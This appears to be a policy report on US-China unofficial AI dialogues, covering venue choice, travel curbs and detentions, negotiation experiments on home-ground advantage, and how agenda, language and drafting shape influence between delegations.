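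In 2026 detention became a more serious worry. Min Zin, a US citizen who heads a think tank on Myanmar, accepted a Chinese professor's invitation to a three-day workshop on economic cooperation. Chinese authorities detained him when he landed in Kunming on 3 June. NPR's *China arrests a U.S. scholar with a history of Myanmar activism* (2026) reports that China suspects him of espionage. The US government calls the detention wrongful and the allegations unfounded, according to NDTV's *US Scholar Went To China For A Workshop. Then He Stopped Responding*. It has also found the detention of Youlin Chen, an American seismologist, to be wrongful. CBS News' *China rejects report that U.S. scientist Youlin Chen is being wrongfully detained* (2026) reports that China rejected the word "wrongful" but did not deny that Chen was in prison.

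Neither case involved an AI dialogue. US officials believe that Min Zin's past activism and his research on US government grants may have drawn the attention of Chinese security agencies, and few AI experts have a similar history. American experts also continued to attend AI meetings in Shanghai and Beijing that summer. But Min Zin had attended a Chinese government-supported conference in October 2025 without trouble, so a safe first visit is little reassurance about the next one.

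Chinese participants have trouble getting permission to leave China. The country has long restricted foreign travel by prominent university researchers, nuclear scientists and executives of state companies. In May 2026, Bloomberg reported, citing unnamed sources, that China had begun requiring leading AI specialists at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek to get official approval for trips abroad (carried by The Straits Times as *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms*). By September, some of their spouses and children also needed approval, even for short trips, according to The Business Times' *China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent* (2026).

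Separate rules that took effect on 15 September let the Chinese authorities ban citizens from leaving the country if they break technology export regulations. People who engage in illegal activities abroad can lose the right to leave for six months to three years after they return. In AFP's *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026), the political scientist Chong Ja Ian says the rules give the government a wide remit, and that outsiders will learn how it uses them only from actual cases. This uncertainty might deter an engineer from discussing model testing with Americans, even in Geneva.

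Meeting in a third country does little to get around these restrictions, because the approval requirement applies to every foreign destination. It was more useful in 2025, when the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Chinese authorities had told leading AI founders and researchers to avoid visiting the United States, but had not banned such trips. An organiser could get around that advice by meeting in Singapore. Under the 2026 restrictions, the simplest way to include an engineer from DeepSeek is probably to meet in China. However, the restrictions on private companies can't explain why IDAIS met in Beijing in 2024 and Shanghai in 2025, since both meetings took place before them.

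### Devices and the pandemic

If the Chinese consulate's account of Honolulu is accurate, Chinese participants have reason to worry about taking a phone or laptop through an American airport. Meeting in a third country avoids the rival's border officers but not its intelligence services. The former US official who spoke to DefenseScoop before the Thailand meeting assumed that someone at every session was there to collect information on the Americans. The official didn't mind, because the Americans wanted Beijing to hear their ideas and an intelligence report would deliver them faster. Guest and colleagues do not include device security among their criteria for a location.

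The pandemic used to be a much bigger obstacle to meeting in person. SCMP's *Why Tianjin?* describes how quarantine and flight rules led China to hold most of its official diplomacy outside Beijing in 2021. Lee and Thornton (2023) report in *Avoiding Fatalism in U.S.-China Relations* on a Track 2 dialogue that brought American and Chinese experts together in May 2023 for the first time since the pandemic halted international travel. By 2025 experts from both countries were meeting regularly in Beijing and Shanghai, so the pandemic no longer explains the choice of a third country.

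### The political reasons

One political reason to meet in a third country is that a side that always travels to the other's capital can look like it is asking for something. Heads of state are sensitive to this. In November 2026 Xi Jinping greeted Donald Trump at the airport in Shenzhen, which he had not done for any other leader since taking office in 2013. Trump had done the same for him near Washington two months earlier, and an analyst quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* calls Xi's gesture "just a reciprocal move".

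Presidents who expect to keep meeting can take turns hosting. Organisers of a small dialogue may not know whether they will have the money or permission for another round, so it is simpler to meet in a neutral country, where neither side ends up owing the other a visit. This is an inference, and the closest support for it in Guest and colleagues is their remark about symbolic control. It also isn't obvious that a computer scientist cares as much as a president about being the guest.

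Participants may also want to avoid criticism at home. Guest and colleagues warn that some people could see meeting a rival's experts as illegitimate or even treacherous. They point out that the Johnson administration kept its distance from Pugwash because it feared being accused of dealing with communist stooges. They suggest inviting people from several countries, including participants with different views of the rival, and making clear that everyone speaks only for themselves, but they don't suggest moving the meeting.

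Some indirect evidence suggests that location matters here too. In The Star's *Will China travel hurt US students' careers?* (2026), American students and educators say that worries about future security clearances discourage some young people from studying in China. A former official who hopes to return to government might similarly prefer Venice to Beijing because of how the trip would look, even though the Chinese experts at the talks would be the same.

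The last political argument for neutral ground is that a dialogue there can continue when relations get worse. The Brookings-Tsinghua series survived an intensifying rivalry. But the nuclear talks that moved between Beijing and Hawaii lasted 15 years without a neutral venue. Santoro and Gromoll say the Chinese rarely cancelled or postponed a session before 2018, and that even when US arms sales to Taiwan angered Beijing, the talks usually went ahead without much delay.

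The American side suspended those talks in 2019 because China refused to move to official talks, was sending less senior people, and had been unable to host the Beijing rounds in 2018 and 2019. Meeting in a third country could have solved only the hosting problem. Organisers can move to a third country when a host drops out, but doing so can't make a reluctant government take part.

Recent meetings in China are weaker evidence about periods when relations are bad, because many followed the tariff truce that the US and China agreed in October 2025. That December, a dialogue on strategic stability, including AI's effects on nuclear security, held its third round in Beijing. Its organisers were a Chinese institute and the British mediation organisation Inter Mediate, according to CUSEF (2025), the Hong Kong foundation that supported it. In April 2026 a long-running economic dialogue held its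 30th round in Shanghai, according to Shanghai Advanced Institute of Finance's *2026 U.S.-China Track II Economic Dialogue Convened in Shanghai* (2026). One analyst interviewed by CNA expects more retaliation between the two countries once a new US Congress convenes in January 2027. If he is right, organisers may soon have more reason to meet in third countries.

### What makes a place neutral?

Alliances are an obvious but incomplete test of whether a country suits both sides. A Chinese scholar may find it easier to enter a US ally than a neutral state, and a country with no alliance may still depend heavily on one of the rivals. The table compares the two countries that Guest and colleagues recommend with three others that have hosted or might host such talks. Americans can make short visits to all five without a visa, though Britain requires an electronic travel authorisation.

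| Country | Military ties | Short visits by Chinese citizens | The host's own interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switzerland | Neutral | Visa needed | Its reputation as a meeting place for rivals |
| Singapore | No alliance with either rival, but US forces use its facilities | Visa-free under a 2024 agreement | Access to US chips and trade with China |
| Thailand | US treaty ally | Visa-free under a 2024 agreement | Access to US chips and trade with China |
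| Italy | NATO member | Visa needed | Ties to Washington, and trade with China after leaving its Belt and Road programme in 2023 |
| United Kingdom | NATO member that shares intelligence with the US | Visa needed | A leading role in AI safety, on which it held the first global summit |

Switzerland has the strongest claim to political neutrality. In *Why Switzerland?*, Shi explains why the US and Chinese governments accepted it for a meeting between senior officials in Zurich in 2021. American presidents had met Soviet and Russian leaders in Geneva, and Switzerland has represented US interests in Iran since the hostage crisis that began in 1979. China's Communist Party remembers that Switzerland helped it reach out to the West during the Cold War. Both sides therefore have reasons to trust the Swiss, which is probably more useful than formal neutrality.

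Venues are harder to compare on security. Chinese participants might reasonably suspect that British intelligence would share anything it overheard with the Americans, and they might have a milder version of the same worry about Italy. Yet Chinese scientists attended IDAIS meetings in both countries. This may have been easier because they were writing statements for publication, whereas the group in Thailand was discussing how weapons fail.

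The host's experts can also affect the balance. Guest and colleagues note that India is the only one of the top ten producers of AI research that is neither a rival nor a clear US ally. If organisers fill seats with the host's leading scientists, the meeting is therefore likely to lean towards the United States, whatever the host's government thinks.

Singapore and Thailand, the easiest of the five for Chinese visitors to enter, gained a direct stake in the technology dispute in November 2026. On the 16th, the US Commerce Department released a rule requiring exporters to get a licence before shipping advanced AI chips to Singapore, Thailand, Malaysia, Indonesia or Brazil. The rule took effect three days later and exempts buyers with headquarters in the United States if they meet reporting requirements. According to *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026), a summary by the law firm A&O Shearman, the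 department sees an unacceptable risk that chips sent to these countries will be diverted to places such as China.

US officials will decide each application partly on how well the destination country controls its own exports and works with Washington on enforcement. They may also consider import restrictions against countries that tolerate evasion, according to Asianet Newsable's *US Tightens Restrictions On Remote Access To Advanced AI Computing Power*. This gives Singapore and Thailand a commercial reason to keep Washington satisfied. China's commerce ministry objected to the rule and threatened countermeasures, so Singapore and Thailand could come under pressure from both sides.

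None of this shows that either government would interfere in a private meeting, and the rule came two and a half years after the known AI meeting in Thailand. It matters most if the agenda includes chips or data centres, because a Chinese participant could then fairly ask whether a Singaporean chair was free to be even-handed. A discussion of how to test a model before release would raise much less suspicion.

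Switzerland is less exposed to the dispute than the five countries because it has not been singled out as a likely route for smuggled chips, but it isn't entirely unaffected. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that the same rule restricts chips for data centres anywhere in the world that provide large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. A Swiss data centre with Chinese customers would have to comply.

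### Are third countries worth the trouble?

Critics can object that third countries cost more, keep serving officials away and hide the talks from the public. They are probably right about cost, since both delegations have to fly and the organisers may have to hire rooms that a university in Beijing or Washington would have lent them. Guest and colleagues don't discuss price in their advice on location, but they do give a reason to spend the money, which is that meals and excursions build trust and people far from their offices are less likely to skip them.

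A minister can drop in on a meeting in the capital more easily than one in Venice. When IDAIS met in Beijing, it took its proposals to senior Chinese officials. Members of the Thailand group instead talked to officials at home, as the Americans did at the Pentagon. This works only if officials make time for them, and the Americans could only hope that their Chinese counterparts were also talking to officials. But distance alone doesn't keep officials away. Serving Chinese officers attended the nuclear dialogue for years, even though it regularly met in Hawaii.

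Brookings says it is discreet about its meetings partly to prepare the two governments for direct talks. Guest and colleagues also favour confidentiality for this kind of meeting, but admit that it can reduce accountability in harmful ways. They describe a more open approach at the 1975 Asilomar conference in California, where scientists discussed the risks of genetic engineering. Its main organiser, Paul Berg, thought that inviting journalists had made the recommendations more legitimate, because nobody could dismiss them as the product of a secretive meeting.

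The choice of country has little to do with how much the public learns. IDAIS published a statement from Venice, while the summer 2026 meetings in China produced no known public text. Organisers who want more openness can invite reporters or publish a summary wherever they meet.

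## Does the venue give one side an advantage?

In a few experiments, people who bargained on their own ground did better than their visitors. The participants were students negotiating a price or a prison sentence, and none of the experiments involved an AI dialogue, so applying the results to one takes some guesswork. In an unofficial dialogue, the host's main advantage is probably that its own people can all get there.

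### What hosts and visitors gain

In *My Place or Yours?* (Tufts Magazine, 2008), Jeswald Salacuse, a law professor and former dean of the Fletcher School at Tufts University, lists the usual advantages of hosting. Hosts know their surroundings, which usually makes them more confident. They choose the room, the seating and the social events, and can easily consult an expert or a superior. They also save money and sleep at home, whereas visitors who miss their families may accept a poor deal or break off talks to finish sooner. In his chapter *Your Place or Mine?* (2013), Salacuse calls the choice of site an important tactical decision. The chapter also covers control of media access.

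A host state also has advantages that a company doesn't. Its security services can watch a foreign delegation more easily at home than abroad, and its press may be friendlier to its own side. The home delegation can also be larger, because adding a local expert costs very little. This may partly explain why IDAIS had a higher share of Chinese signatories in Beijing than at Ditchley Park or in Venice.

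Visiting the other side also has advantages. It shows how much the visitors want an agreement and lets them see their counterparts' institutions for themselves. Salacuse gives the example of a homeowner who wants to add a room and should hold some of the meetings at the builder's office, to see whether the builder has the resources to do the work. The equivalent for AI might be a visit to the laboratory where a company tests its models, which would be hard to arrange if the talks were held in Geneva.

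For this reason, Salacuse thinks a third place is usually appropriate only when the parties don't need to learn more about each other. He makes an exception for serious disputes, where a neutral location away from each side's supporters may be best. Both considerations apply to American and Chinese AI experts, since their countries are rivals and each side has a lot to learn about the other.

Shapiro Negotiations, a training firm, points out that visitors can claim not to have the right information with them, while hosts have their files to hand. Visitors can also end a meeting by flying home, which is easier than asking guests to leave. Both tactics are useful to someone under pressure to sign a contract. They matter much less in a Track 2 meeting, where nobody needs an excuse for delay because nobody can commit a government to anything.

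All of this is practical advice, and much of it is common sense. It does not show how large the host's advantage is.

### What the experiments found

Brown and Baer (2011), in *Location in negotiation*, measured the advantage by giving students an office. Washington University in St. Louis' *Playing hardball in negotiations* describes the three experiments. In the first, one student in each pair, the "resident", had 20 minutes to settle into a private office. The resident chose a chair and some posters, put a name outside the door, wrote a schedule on the board, checked email and received a key. The experimenters told the other student, the visitor, that the resident had the office for a data-entry job with a professor. The two then negotiated over the price of coffee.

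Residents clearly outperformed visitors as both buyers and sellers, according to a summary by the consultancy Influence at Work. Markus Baer says that people negotiating on home ground can expect to claim between 60% and 160% more value than their visitors. If the two sides had $100 to divide, the split would be between $62–$38 and $72–$28, which is a very large effect given that the residents had spent only 20 minutes decorating.

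The experiment also included a "neutral" condition, in which students believed that the other person had no lasting claim to the office and had just arrived a little earlier. These students did worse than residents and better than visitors, so being the host seems to help and being the visitor seems to hurt. A neutral room might therefore help whichever side would have been the visitor, but the experiment did not test meetings where both sides travel to a place that belongs to neither.

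The second experiment added a questionnaire on confidence before the negotiation. Differences in confidence explained part of the residents' advantage. In the third, the experimenters gave visitors a fake assessment and told them it showed they were skilled negotiators. This boost to their confidence helped eliminate the home advantage. Baer suggests that training could do the same for real negotiators and would be cheaper than sending two delegations to Switzerland.

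The effect could be larger or smaller among professionals. Influence at Work argues that if an office borrowed for 20 minutes makes this much difference, a real home or workplace should make more. But a professor who has spent decades speaking in other people's conference rooms may barely notice whose room it is.

Nobody appears to have published a replication, but an older experiment supports the same conclusion. In *Effects of Environmental Context in Negotiating Situations*, Martindale (1971) put 60 male students into 30 pairs, and each pair met in one member's dormitory room. One student played a defence lawyer and the other a prosecutor, and they had to agree on a prison sentence in a fictional case. Martindale counted a sentence under 37 months as a win for the defence and one over 37 months as a win for the prosecution.

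Students negotiating in their own room won 21 of the 30 negotiations, lost five and reached deadlock in four. The average sentence was 22 months when the defence lawyer was in their own room and 60 months when the prosecutor was. If location made no difference, a result as lopsided as 21 to 5 would occur by chance about once in 400 tries.

The size of the advantage is less certain. The home side won 81% of the 26 negotiations that produced a winner. In sport, home teams win about 60% of games, according to *The Home Field Advantage in Athletics* (Jamieson, 2010), which combined the results of many earlier studies. With so few negotiations, the true figure for Martindale's students could also be close to 60%.

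Martindale also recorded how long each student spoke. Location accounted for about half of the variation in speaking time, while their scores on a personality test of dominance accounted for 7%. This result is the most relevant to Track 2, where there may be nothing to win but speaking time is always limited. However, Martindale thought the findings applied to competitive meetings, and expected people to behave quite differently when they meet as friends or for noncompetitive business.

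### Do peace talks go better on neutral ground?

Bercovitch and Lamare (1993), in *The Process of International Mediation*, assembled data on real international disputes and attempts to mediate them, to find the conditions that go with success. Even good data of this kind can't easily isolate the effect of a venue, because the parties choose where to meet and their reasons for choosing may also affect the outcome.

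Bercovitch and Jackson (2001) found in *Negotiation or Mediation?* that states tend to negotiate directly when a dispute is fairly simple and the two sides are about equally powerful. They tend to bring in mediators for longer, more intense disputes between unequal parties. If the mediated disputes are also the ones that end up in third countries, talks there will fail more often even if the location helps.

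There is also a bias in the other direction, because enemies who can't agree on a venue may never meet and so don't appear in the records. Parties who have settled on a neutral city have already shown that they can agree on something. Martindale recalls that arguments over the site, and then the shape of the table, delayed negotiations to end the Vietnam War.

It's hard to tell from individual cases whether the venue gives one side an advantage. Egypt and Israel reached an agreement in 1978 at Camp David, the US president's retreat in Maryland. The Syrian government and opposition met in Geneva in 2014 and achieved almost nothing. Both meetings took place in a third country, and their different outcomes had little to do with the venue.

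### Which advantages survive in a Track 2 meeting?

In an unofficial dialogue, one side can usually gain without the other losing. If a Chinese participant learns how American companies track accidents involving their models, the Americans haven't necessarily lost anything. When two students negotiate over the price of coffee, by contrast, every dollar the seller gains is a dollar the buyer loses. The host of a dialogue therefore has less to gain by outperforming the guests, and may even want them to speak up, since the aim is to hear what they think.

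The participants also meet repeatedly. The Brookings and Tsinghua teams have done so for years, so any nervousness about being in a stranger's office has presumably worn off. A host who took advantage of the visitors would have to face them again at the next round. For both reasons, the confidence effect in Brown and Baer's experiments is probably much weaker in an established dialogue. It might still matter at a first meeting, or for a junior scientist who has never met anyone from the other country.

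Speaking time is a partial exception, because one side can explain its ideas only while the other listens. Martindale describes a 1951 experiment in which mathematics students first solved a problem alone and then chose a solution as a group. The groups tended to adopt the solution favoured by whoever had talked most. The talkative students may simply have had better solutions. But if hosts do talk more, participants in a dialogue held only in Beijing or only in Washington could gradually come to describe AI accidents in the host country's terms, without anybody intending it.

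The host's control over the room and timetable should also matter less than in a commercial negotiation, because the two sides usually agree on the agenda beforehand. A friendly press helps little while the meeting is confidential, though it could help the host present a joint statement as its own achievement.

The host's practical advantages are the most likely to carry over to unofficial talks, because they don't depend on the two sides competing. A scientist who cannot get a visa will miss a seminar as well as a negotiation, and jet lag makes it as hard to explore ideas as to bargain. Surveillance may even be more useful to the host of an unofficial dialogue, since what people say when they speak freely is much of what an intelligence service would want to know.

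### The same meeting in three cities

Suppose ten American and ten Chinese experts want to spend two days in June discussing an AI incident channel, a way for the two governments to tell each other quickly about serious AI accidents. Each delegation would ideally include an engineer from a leading AI company, a retired military officer and someone who knows which government office would receive the reports. The table shows how the choice of city might affect each delegation under the travel conditions of late 2026.

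| | Washington | Beijing | Geneva |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can attend easily | Americans, including serving officials | Chinese participants, including company engineers and serving officials | Americans, who need no visa |
| Who may be missing | Chinese experts without a visa; Chinese engineers without approval to travel | Americans who can't get a visa or are afraid to go | Chinese engineers without approval to travel; busy officials from both sides |
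| Who can consult officials face to face overnight | Americans | Chinese participants | Neither side, apart from any diplomats posted in Geneva |
| Who bears the risk | Chinese visitors, whom border officers may question or send home | American visitors, who face a small risk of detention | Neither side at the other's border, but Chinese participants still answer to their own authorities |

Who attends could change what the group recommends. If an engineer from DeepSeek can't get permission to travel to Washington, American engineers will explain how their companies notice that a model has misbehaved, and the group will probably design the channel around their account. Nobody will be there to point out that a Chinese company would notice different things or report them to a different office. If the group meets in Beijing instead, an American engineer is more likely to be the one who can't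 attend.

Meeting in Geneva would solve the attendance problem only for the Americans, because the Chinese engineers would need approval to go there too. On attendance alone, Beijing might be the fairest of the three venues, provided the Americans are willing to go.

Visitors and hosts have different advantages when they consult their officials overnight. In June, Washington is 12 hours behind Beijing, so when the first day of a Washington meeting ends at 6 p.m., it is 6 a.m. in Beijing. Officials there have a full working day to consider a question from the Chinese delegation before the second session. American officials have gone home for the evening, but the American delegation can meet one for dinner and speak privately, while the Chinese delegation has to trust a phone or laptop in a rival's capital. When the meeting is in Beijing, these advantages are reversed.

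Geneva's time zone makes it slightly easier for American participants to consult officials at home than for Chinese participants, though both can get an answer in time. When it is 6 p.m. in Geneva, it is noon in Washington and midnight in Beijing. The Americans can therefore spend the evening on the phone to officials who are at work, while the Chinese can send a question before bed and call at 7 a.m., when it is 1 p.m. in Beijing. This matters less than it would in official talks, because Track 2 participants don't need instructions. Reaching officials quickly would still be useful if someone wanted to know whether a ministry already had an office that could run the channel.

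Geneva does best on jet lag, because its time difference with both Washington and Beijing is six hours in June. Singapore keeps the same time as Beijing, so the Chinese delegation would arrive there fairly rested, while the Americans would be as tired as if they had flown to China.

### What neutral ground leaves unequal

Meeting in Geneva avoids the imbalance of one side hosting. Neither delegation has to go through the other's border control or sit in a building the other controls, and neither can fill the room with local colleagues. A neutral venue helps most at the start of a dialogue, when the participants don't know each other, and when relations are bad enough that visiting the rival's capital feels dangerous.

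Changing the venue doesn't remove the differences between participants, including how close they are to their governments and how freely they can speak. An American who works for a leading developer can describe an accident from the inside, but a scholar of international relations can't. The working language also stays the same unless the organisers change it.

Meeting on neutral ground also means that neither side sees where the other works. In a Tufts Magazine column, Salacuse suggests alternating between the two sides' headquarters when talks continue over several rounds. Experts designing an incident channel could then visit the office in each capital that is supposed to receive the warning and learn, for example, whether it is staffed at night.

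## Which parts of the format decide who has influence in the room?

The choice of topics probably matters most, because people tend to lead discussions of subjects they know better than the other side does. The best evidence comes from meetings between Jews and Arabs in Israel, which are only a rough guide to talks between two great powers. Money, language and drafting also affect who gets their way, but how much depends on what the participants bring with them.

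### What each side brings

The United States is ahead in AI, though the size of its lead depends on the measure. According to figures collected in *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (Wasil and Durgin, 2024), the American AI market was worth about $104 billion in 2022 and the Chinese one about $40 billion. But the United States supplied 28% of the world's top AI researchers and China 26%, almost the same share. Still, Jack Shanahan says in the NPR report carried by KPBS that China sees itself as the underdog.

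Their lead helps American engineers in technical discussions, because the group will probably start from their account of how models fail, but it also gives them more to hide. Guest and Williams point out that participants can reveal a company's progress just by describing its precautions. If a developer has begun testing its models for a dangerous ability, listeners may conclude that the models are close to having it. Companies may therefore be wary of letting staff attend, while people from the side that is behind can ask questions and give away relatively little.

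A proposal from the side that is ahead can also look self-serving. In September 2026, American AI companies pushed for a global agreement to slow the development of the most advanced systems, and NPR reported that the idea was poorly received in China. Part of the reason is presumably that a slowdown could leave the Americans ahead.

Chinese participants' closer ties to their government may limit what they can say. But they can more easily take an idea they like to a ministry, and Americans may listen to them more carefully for clues to Beijing's views. American scholars are freer to criticise Washington's policies, but officials there don't have to listen to them. Scott Kennedy of CSIS told NPR that unofficial dialogues need some government support on both sides to work. If only one government is paying attention, its participants may have the most influence on policy even if they say the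 least in the meeting.

The side that wants the talks less has another advantage. Guest and Williams note that US policymakers sometimes complain that they have to make concessions to China just to get a dialogue. That complaint is about governments, but an institute that doesn't mind missing the next round can likewise hold out for a better agenda.

### What goes on the agenda

In *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) looked for subjects on which the two countries already think alike. In April 2024 they collected 30 Chinese and 14 American documents, including regulations, technical standards, company white papers and the papers companies publish when they release a model. Researchers fluent in Chinese and English read the documents in the original and marked 430 passages about AI risks or AI governance, using a classification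 scheme adapted from one at Georgetown University. Two of the researchers then separately rated how much the countries' views overlapped on each subject and settled their disagreements by discussion.

| Overlap | Risks | Ways of governing AI |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Users not knowing how a system works or decides; unreliable systems | Using AI to improve safety; bringing different groups together to discuss AI |
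| Moderate | Failure in unusual conditions; bias; models that nobody can explain; dangerous capabilities; weak cybersecurity | Outside audits; licensing or registration; watermarks; testing models, including by simulated attack |
| Weak | Loss of privacy | Risk assessments; disclosure of information; controls on data and computing power; legal liability; pilot schemes |

A "strong" rating means that most of the material showed a similar understanding of the subject, not that either government had promised to do anything. The ratings are also judgements, and the researchers did not measure how consistently different people would classify the same passage. The American half of the comparison is now dated. Executive branch documents supplied 161 of the 189 American passages, and the study relies heavily on a 2023 order by President Biden that has since been rescinded.

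Controls on computing power, of which US limits on chip sales to China are the best-known example, are in the bottom row of the table. The policy version of the study, *Promising Topics for US–China Dialogues on AI Safety and Governance*, sets aside subjects that are too sensitive or linked to existing tensions. Guest and Williams also leave export controls on China out of their advice, because they are unsure whether discussing them would be productive. Leaving such subjects out is sensible if the aim is to find agreement, but it may exclude the one on which Chinese participants have the clearest grievance.

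If chips were on the agenda, Chinese participants could explain what export controls have done to their universities and companies, and the Americans would have to defend or disown a policy they can't change. A discussion about losing control of AI would suit the Americans better. Siddiqui and colleagues found some concern in China about AI systems that copy themselves or evade human oversight, but much wider discussion of these dangers in the United States. American participants are therefore more likely to arrive with test results and definitions already prepared.

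However, some people in China also worry about loss of control. The Chinese statements that Wasil and Durgin collected include a national standard under which AI providers should be cautious with any model that can deceive humans, copy itself or modify itself. They also include a paper by Peking University scientists, who warn that an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly becomes far more capable, would inevitably be catastrophic by default. Wasil and Durgin searched specifically for statements that acknowledged extreme risks, so their collection shows that such views exist in China but not how common they are.

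Even when both sides want to discuss a subject, the name it gets on the agenda can favour one of them. When a Chinese state-linked institute began testing AI models for safety, it put hazardous chemicals under "content security", in the same category as gambling and pornography. It later relabelled the category as one of red lines. Biden's order instead dealt with how much AI adds to the danger that someone will make a chemical or biological weapon, beyond the danger from information already on the internet. In a session on content security, Chinese participants can present a working test and the Americans have to explain what it misses, whereas in a session on dangerous capabilities, the Americans have the more developed tests.

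### Research on dialogue between unequal groups

Much of the research on such dialogues starts from the contact hypothesis, which holds that members of hostile groups become less prejudiced if they meet under the right conditions, including equal status in the meeting. Unequal power is therefore central to the theory, but Psaltis and Wagoner (2026), in *Intergroup Relations and the Contact Hypothesis*, say researchers often ignore it. Most studies measured people's attitudes after a meeting, and only a few, such as Rouhana and Korper (1997), looked at what happened during one.

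In *Power relations in intergroup encounters* (2000), Ifat Maoz studied a programme for Jewish and Arab schoolteachers in Israel, where about 80% of the population was Jewish. Pairs of schools met regularly for a year. Maoz, the programme's chief evaluator, used 100 observations, 40 interviews and about 200 documents. Observers recorded how long people spoke, who introduced new topics and who led the work.

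When the teachers discussed ordinary educational subjects, the Jewish teachers talked more and usually decided what to do. The Arab teachers often came late or not at all, and did little of the joint work. When they discussed the conflict between Jews and Arabs, the Arab teachers talked for longer and more often chose the direction of the discussion. They had an advantage because they knew both the Jewish arguments and their own, while most of the Jewish teachers had learned only one version of the history.

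The programme's Jewish directors gradually reduced the time spent discussing the conflict. It took up almost all of the early workshops, then about half of each group's meetings, and finally about a third. The directors argued that dwelling on hard feelings did nothing to strengthen what the two sides had in common. Maoz thinks they also wanted fewer situations in which the Arabs could dominate. But the programme was loosely organised, and teachers from both groups considered discussing the conflict its most important part, so they kept doing it.

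If the same thing happens in AI dialogues, an agenda limited to uncontroversial technical subjects will help the side that knows more about the technology, even if both sides agreed to it. A session on chips would give the other side a chance to lead.

Maoz observed meetings as they happened, so something other than the topic might explain the difference. Hammack and Pilecki (2015), in *Power in History*, ran an experiment with 16 Israeli and Palestinian teenagers at a two-week summer programme in the United States. They randomly assigned the teenagers to two groups, while trying to keep the groups balanced and separate people who knew each other. Facilitators encouraged one group to find common ground and treat each other as individuals. They encouraged the other group to speak as members of their peoples and discuss the imbalance of power between the two peoples. Six people who didn't know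 the purpose of the study then listened to the sessions on history and rated each teenager's influence from 1 to 7.

In the common-ground group, the Jewish Israelis' ratings average 4.4 and the Palestinians' 3.6. In the confrontational group, the averages are 4.5 and 4.7. The confrontational format seems to have helped the Palestinians without making the Israelis less influential. But with nine people in one group and seven in the other, a couple of shy teenagers could account for the difference. The common-ground group's most influential member was a Palestinian, and so were its three least influential. The researchers did not run a statistical test on the ratings because they had so few participants.

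Talking about common ground can also give the weaker side false hopes. In *The Irony of Harmony*, Saguy, Tausch and colleagues (2009) divided students into a group with power and a group without it, and had them discuss either what the groups had in common or how they differed. The powerful group then handed out course credits. According to a summary of the same title from the journal's publisher, the Association for Psychological Science, students in the weaker group expected fairer treatment after talking about similarities, but the powerful group favoured its own members after either conversation.

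Saguy and colleagues also surveyed Arab citizens of Israel. Those with more positive contact with Jews tended to see Jews as fairer, and those who saw Jews as fairer supported social change less. A survey can't show that contact caused these attitudes, since people with milder views may also make more Jewish friends. The researchers suggest discussing common ground together with the inequality, rather than avoiding common ground.

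This suggests some caution about the "sense of shared vulnerability" that Samm Sacks hears in AI dialogues. After two days of agreeing that AI is dangerous, Chinese participants might expect American experts to go home and argue for looser chip controls, and then feel misled when nothing changes. But they are unlikely to forget that the controls exist, so the effect is probably weaker than it was among students who had just met.

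Who speaks and who listens may also matter. Bruneau and Saxe, in *The power of being heard* (2012), paired Mexican immigrants with white Americans in Arizona, and Palestinians with Israelis, over video and text. In each pair, one person wrote about the difficulties of life in their society and the other tried to take in that point of view. The immigrants and Palestinians saw the other group more favourably after being heard, while listening had the larger effect on the white Americans and Israelis. Palestinians who wrote an essay on the same subject but sent it to no one did not change their views. The researchers suggest that unequal power may explain the pattern.

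An organiser could apply this by asking the Chinese delegation to open the session on chips, then asking an American to restate the Chinese case before answering it. That might improve the mood, but the experiment measured attitudes towards the other side, so it doesn't show whether this format would give either side more influence.

None of these results is likely to carry over fully to AI dialogues. Arab citizens of Israel live under a government that the majority controls, and Palestinians in the West Bank live under military occupation. China is a nuclear power with its own AI industry, and its experts can end a dialogue without losing much. Being behind in one technology is also very different from being a minority, and China may catch up. The participants in the studies were mostly students, teenagers and schoolteachers talking about their own lives, while the people in AI dialogues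 are specialists who meet rivals as part of their job. Maoz's finding seems the most likely to carry over, because knowing more about a subject should help a professor as much as a schoolteacher.

### Money, language and the other arrangements

Most of the publicly known grants for AI dialogues come from Western foundations. These foundations may have no say in the agenda, but they help decide which dialogues exist. A foundation that worries about catastrophic accidents is more likely to pay for a meeting on loss of control than for one on access to chips. If a Chinese institution paid half the cost, it would have a stronger claim to half the agenda, though American participants might have to explain at home why they had accepted its money.

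When an institution from each side convenes a dialogue together, as Brookings and Tsinghua do, each can refuse a topic or propose its own. A single convenor has more freedom, and participants who dislike its choices can only complain or stay away. So few people work on AI dialogues that some both study the agenda and help set it. Saad Siddiqui, for example, is the first author of the study of promising topics and works for the Safe AI Forum, which organises IDAIS.

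Organisers have published little about their working languages. English is probably the default when Western scientists take part, and it favours native speakers, who can interrupt, joke and reword a sentence on the spot. The teenagers in Hammack and Pilecki's experiment all spoke English as a second language, so neither side had this advantage. Interpreters can reduce the advantage of native speakers, but if speakers have to pause for an interpreter to repeat each passage, the group covers only about half as much.

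Having learned English does help Chinese participants, because they can read what American companies and officials publish, whereas many Americans can't read a Chinese standard. Siddiqui and colleagues found that a white paper by Tencent, the Chinese technology company, referred to tests done on American models. Guest and Williams cite a survey that asked experts about good practice at AI companies and seems to have included only Western institutions. Like the Arab teachers in Maoz's study, Chinese experts may know both sides' arguments while their counterparts know only their own.

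Whoever writes the first draft of a joint statement has an advantage, because everyone else has to argue for changes. Take a statement on how to check that a model is safe. American companies promised the Biden White House that they would allow independent testing, so an American draft might call for outside audits and leave the Chinese to ask for exceptions. One draft law by Chinese legal scholars would require developers of critical AI systems to assess the risks every year, either themselves or through an outside body. A Chinese draft might therefore call only for annual assessments, and the Americans would have to ask for outside audits. A simple remedy is for each side to bring a draft.

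If everyone must accept a joint text, each side has a veto. This protects the weaker side from having to endorse the stronger side's programme, but it also helps anyone who would be content with no statement. Participants close to their government may use the veto more often, since signing a text with a sentence their government dislikes could get them into trouble. Without a joint text, people may speak more freely, but each delegation gives its officials an account that the other side can't correct, which favours whoever has better access to government.

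The larger the group, the less time each person has to speak. In a two-hour session, 20 people get an average of six minutes each, while six people get 20 minutes. Large groups suit people who arrive with a prepared statement or are senior enough to get the floor, while small groups suit those who are quick and fluent. Inviting equal numbers from each side doesn't ensure equal influence, as the ratings from the common-ground group show.

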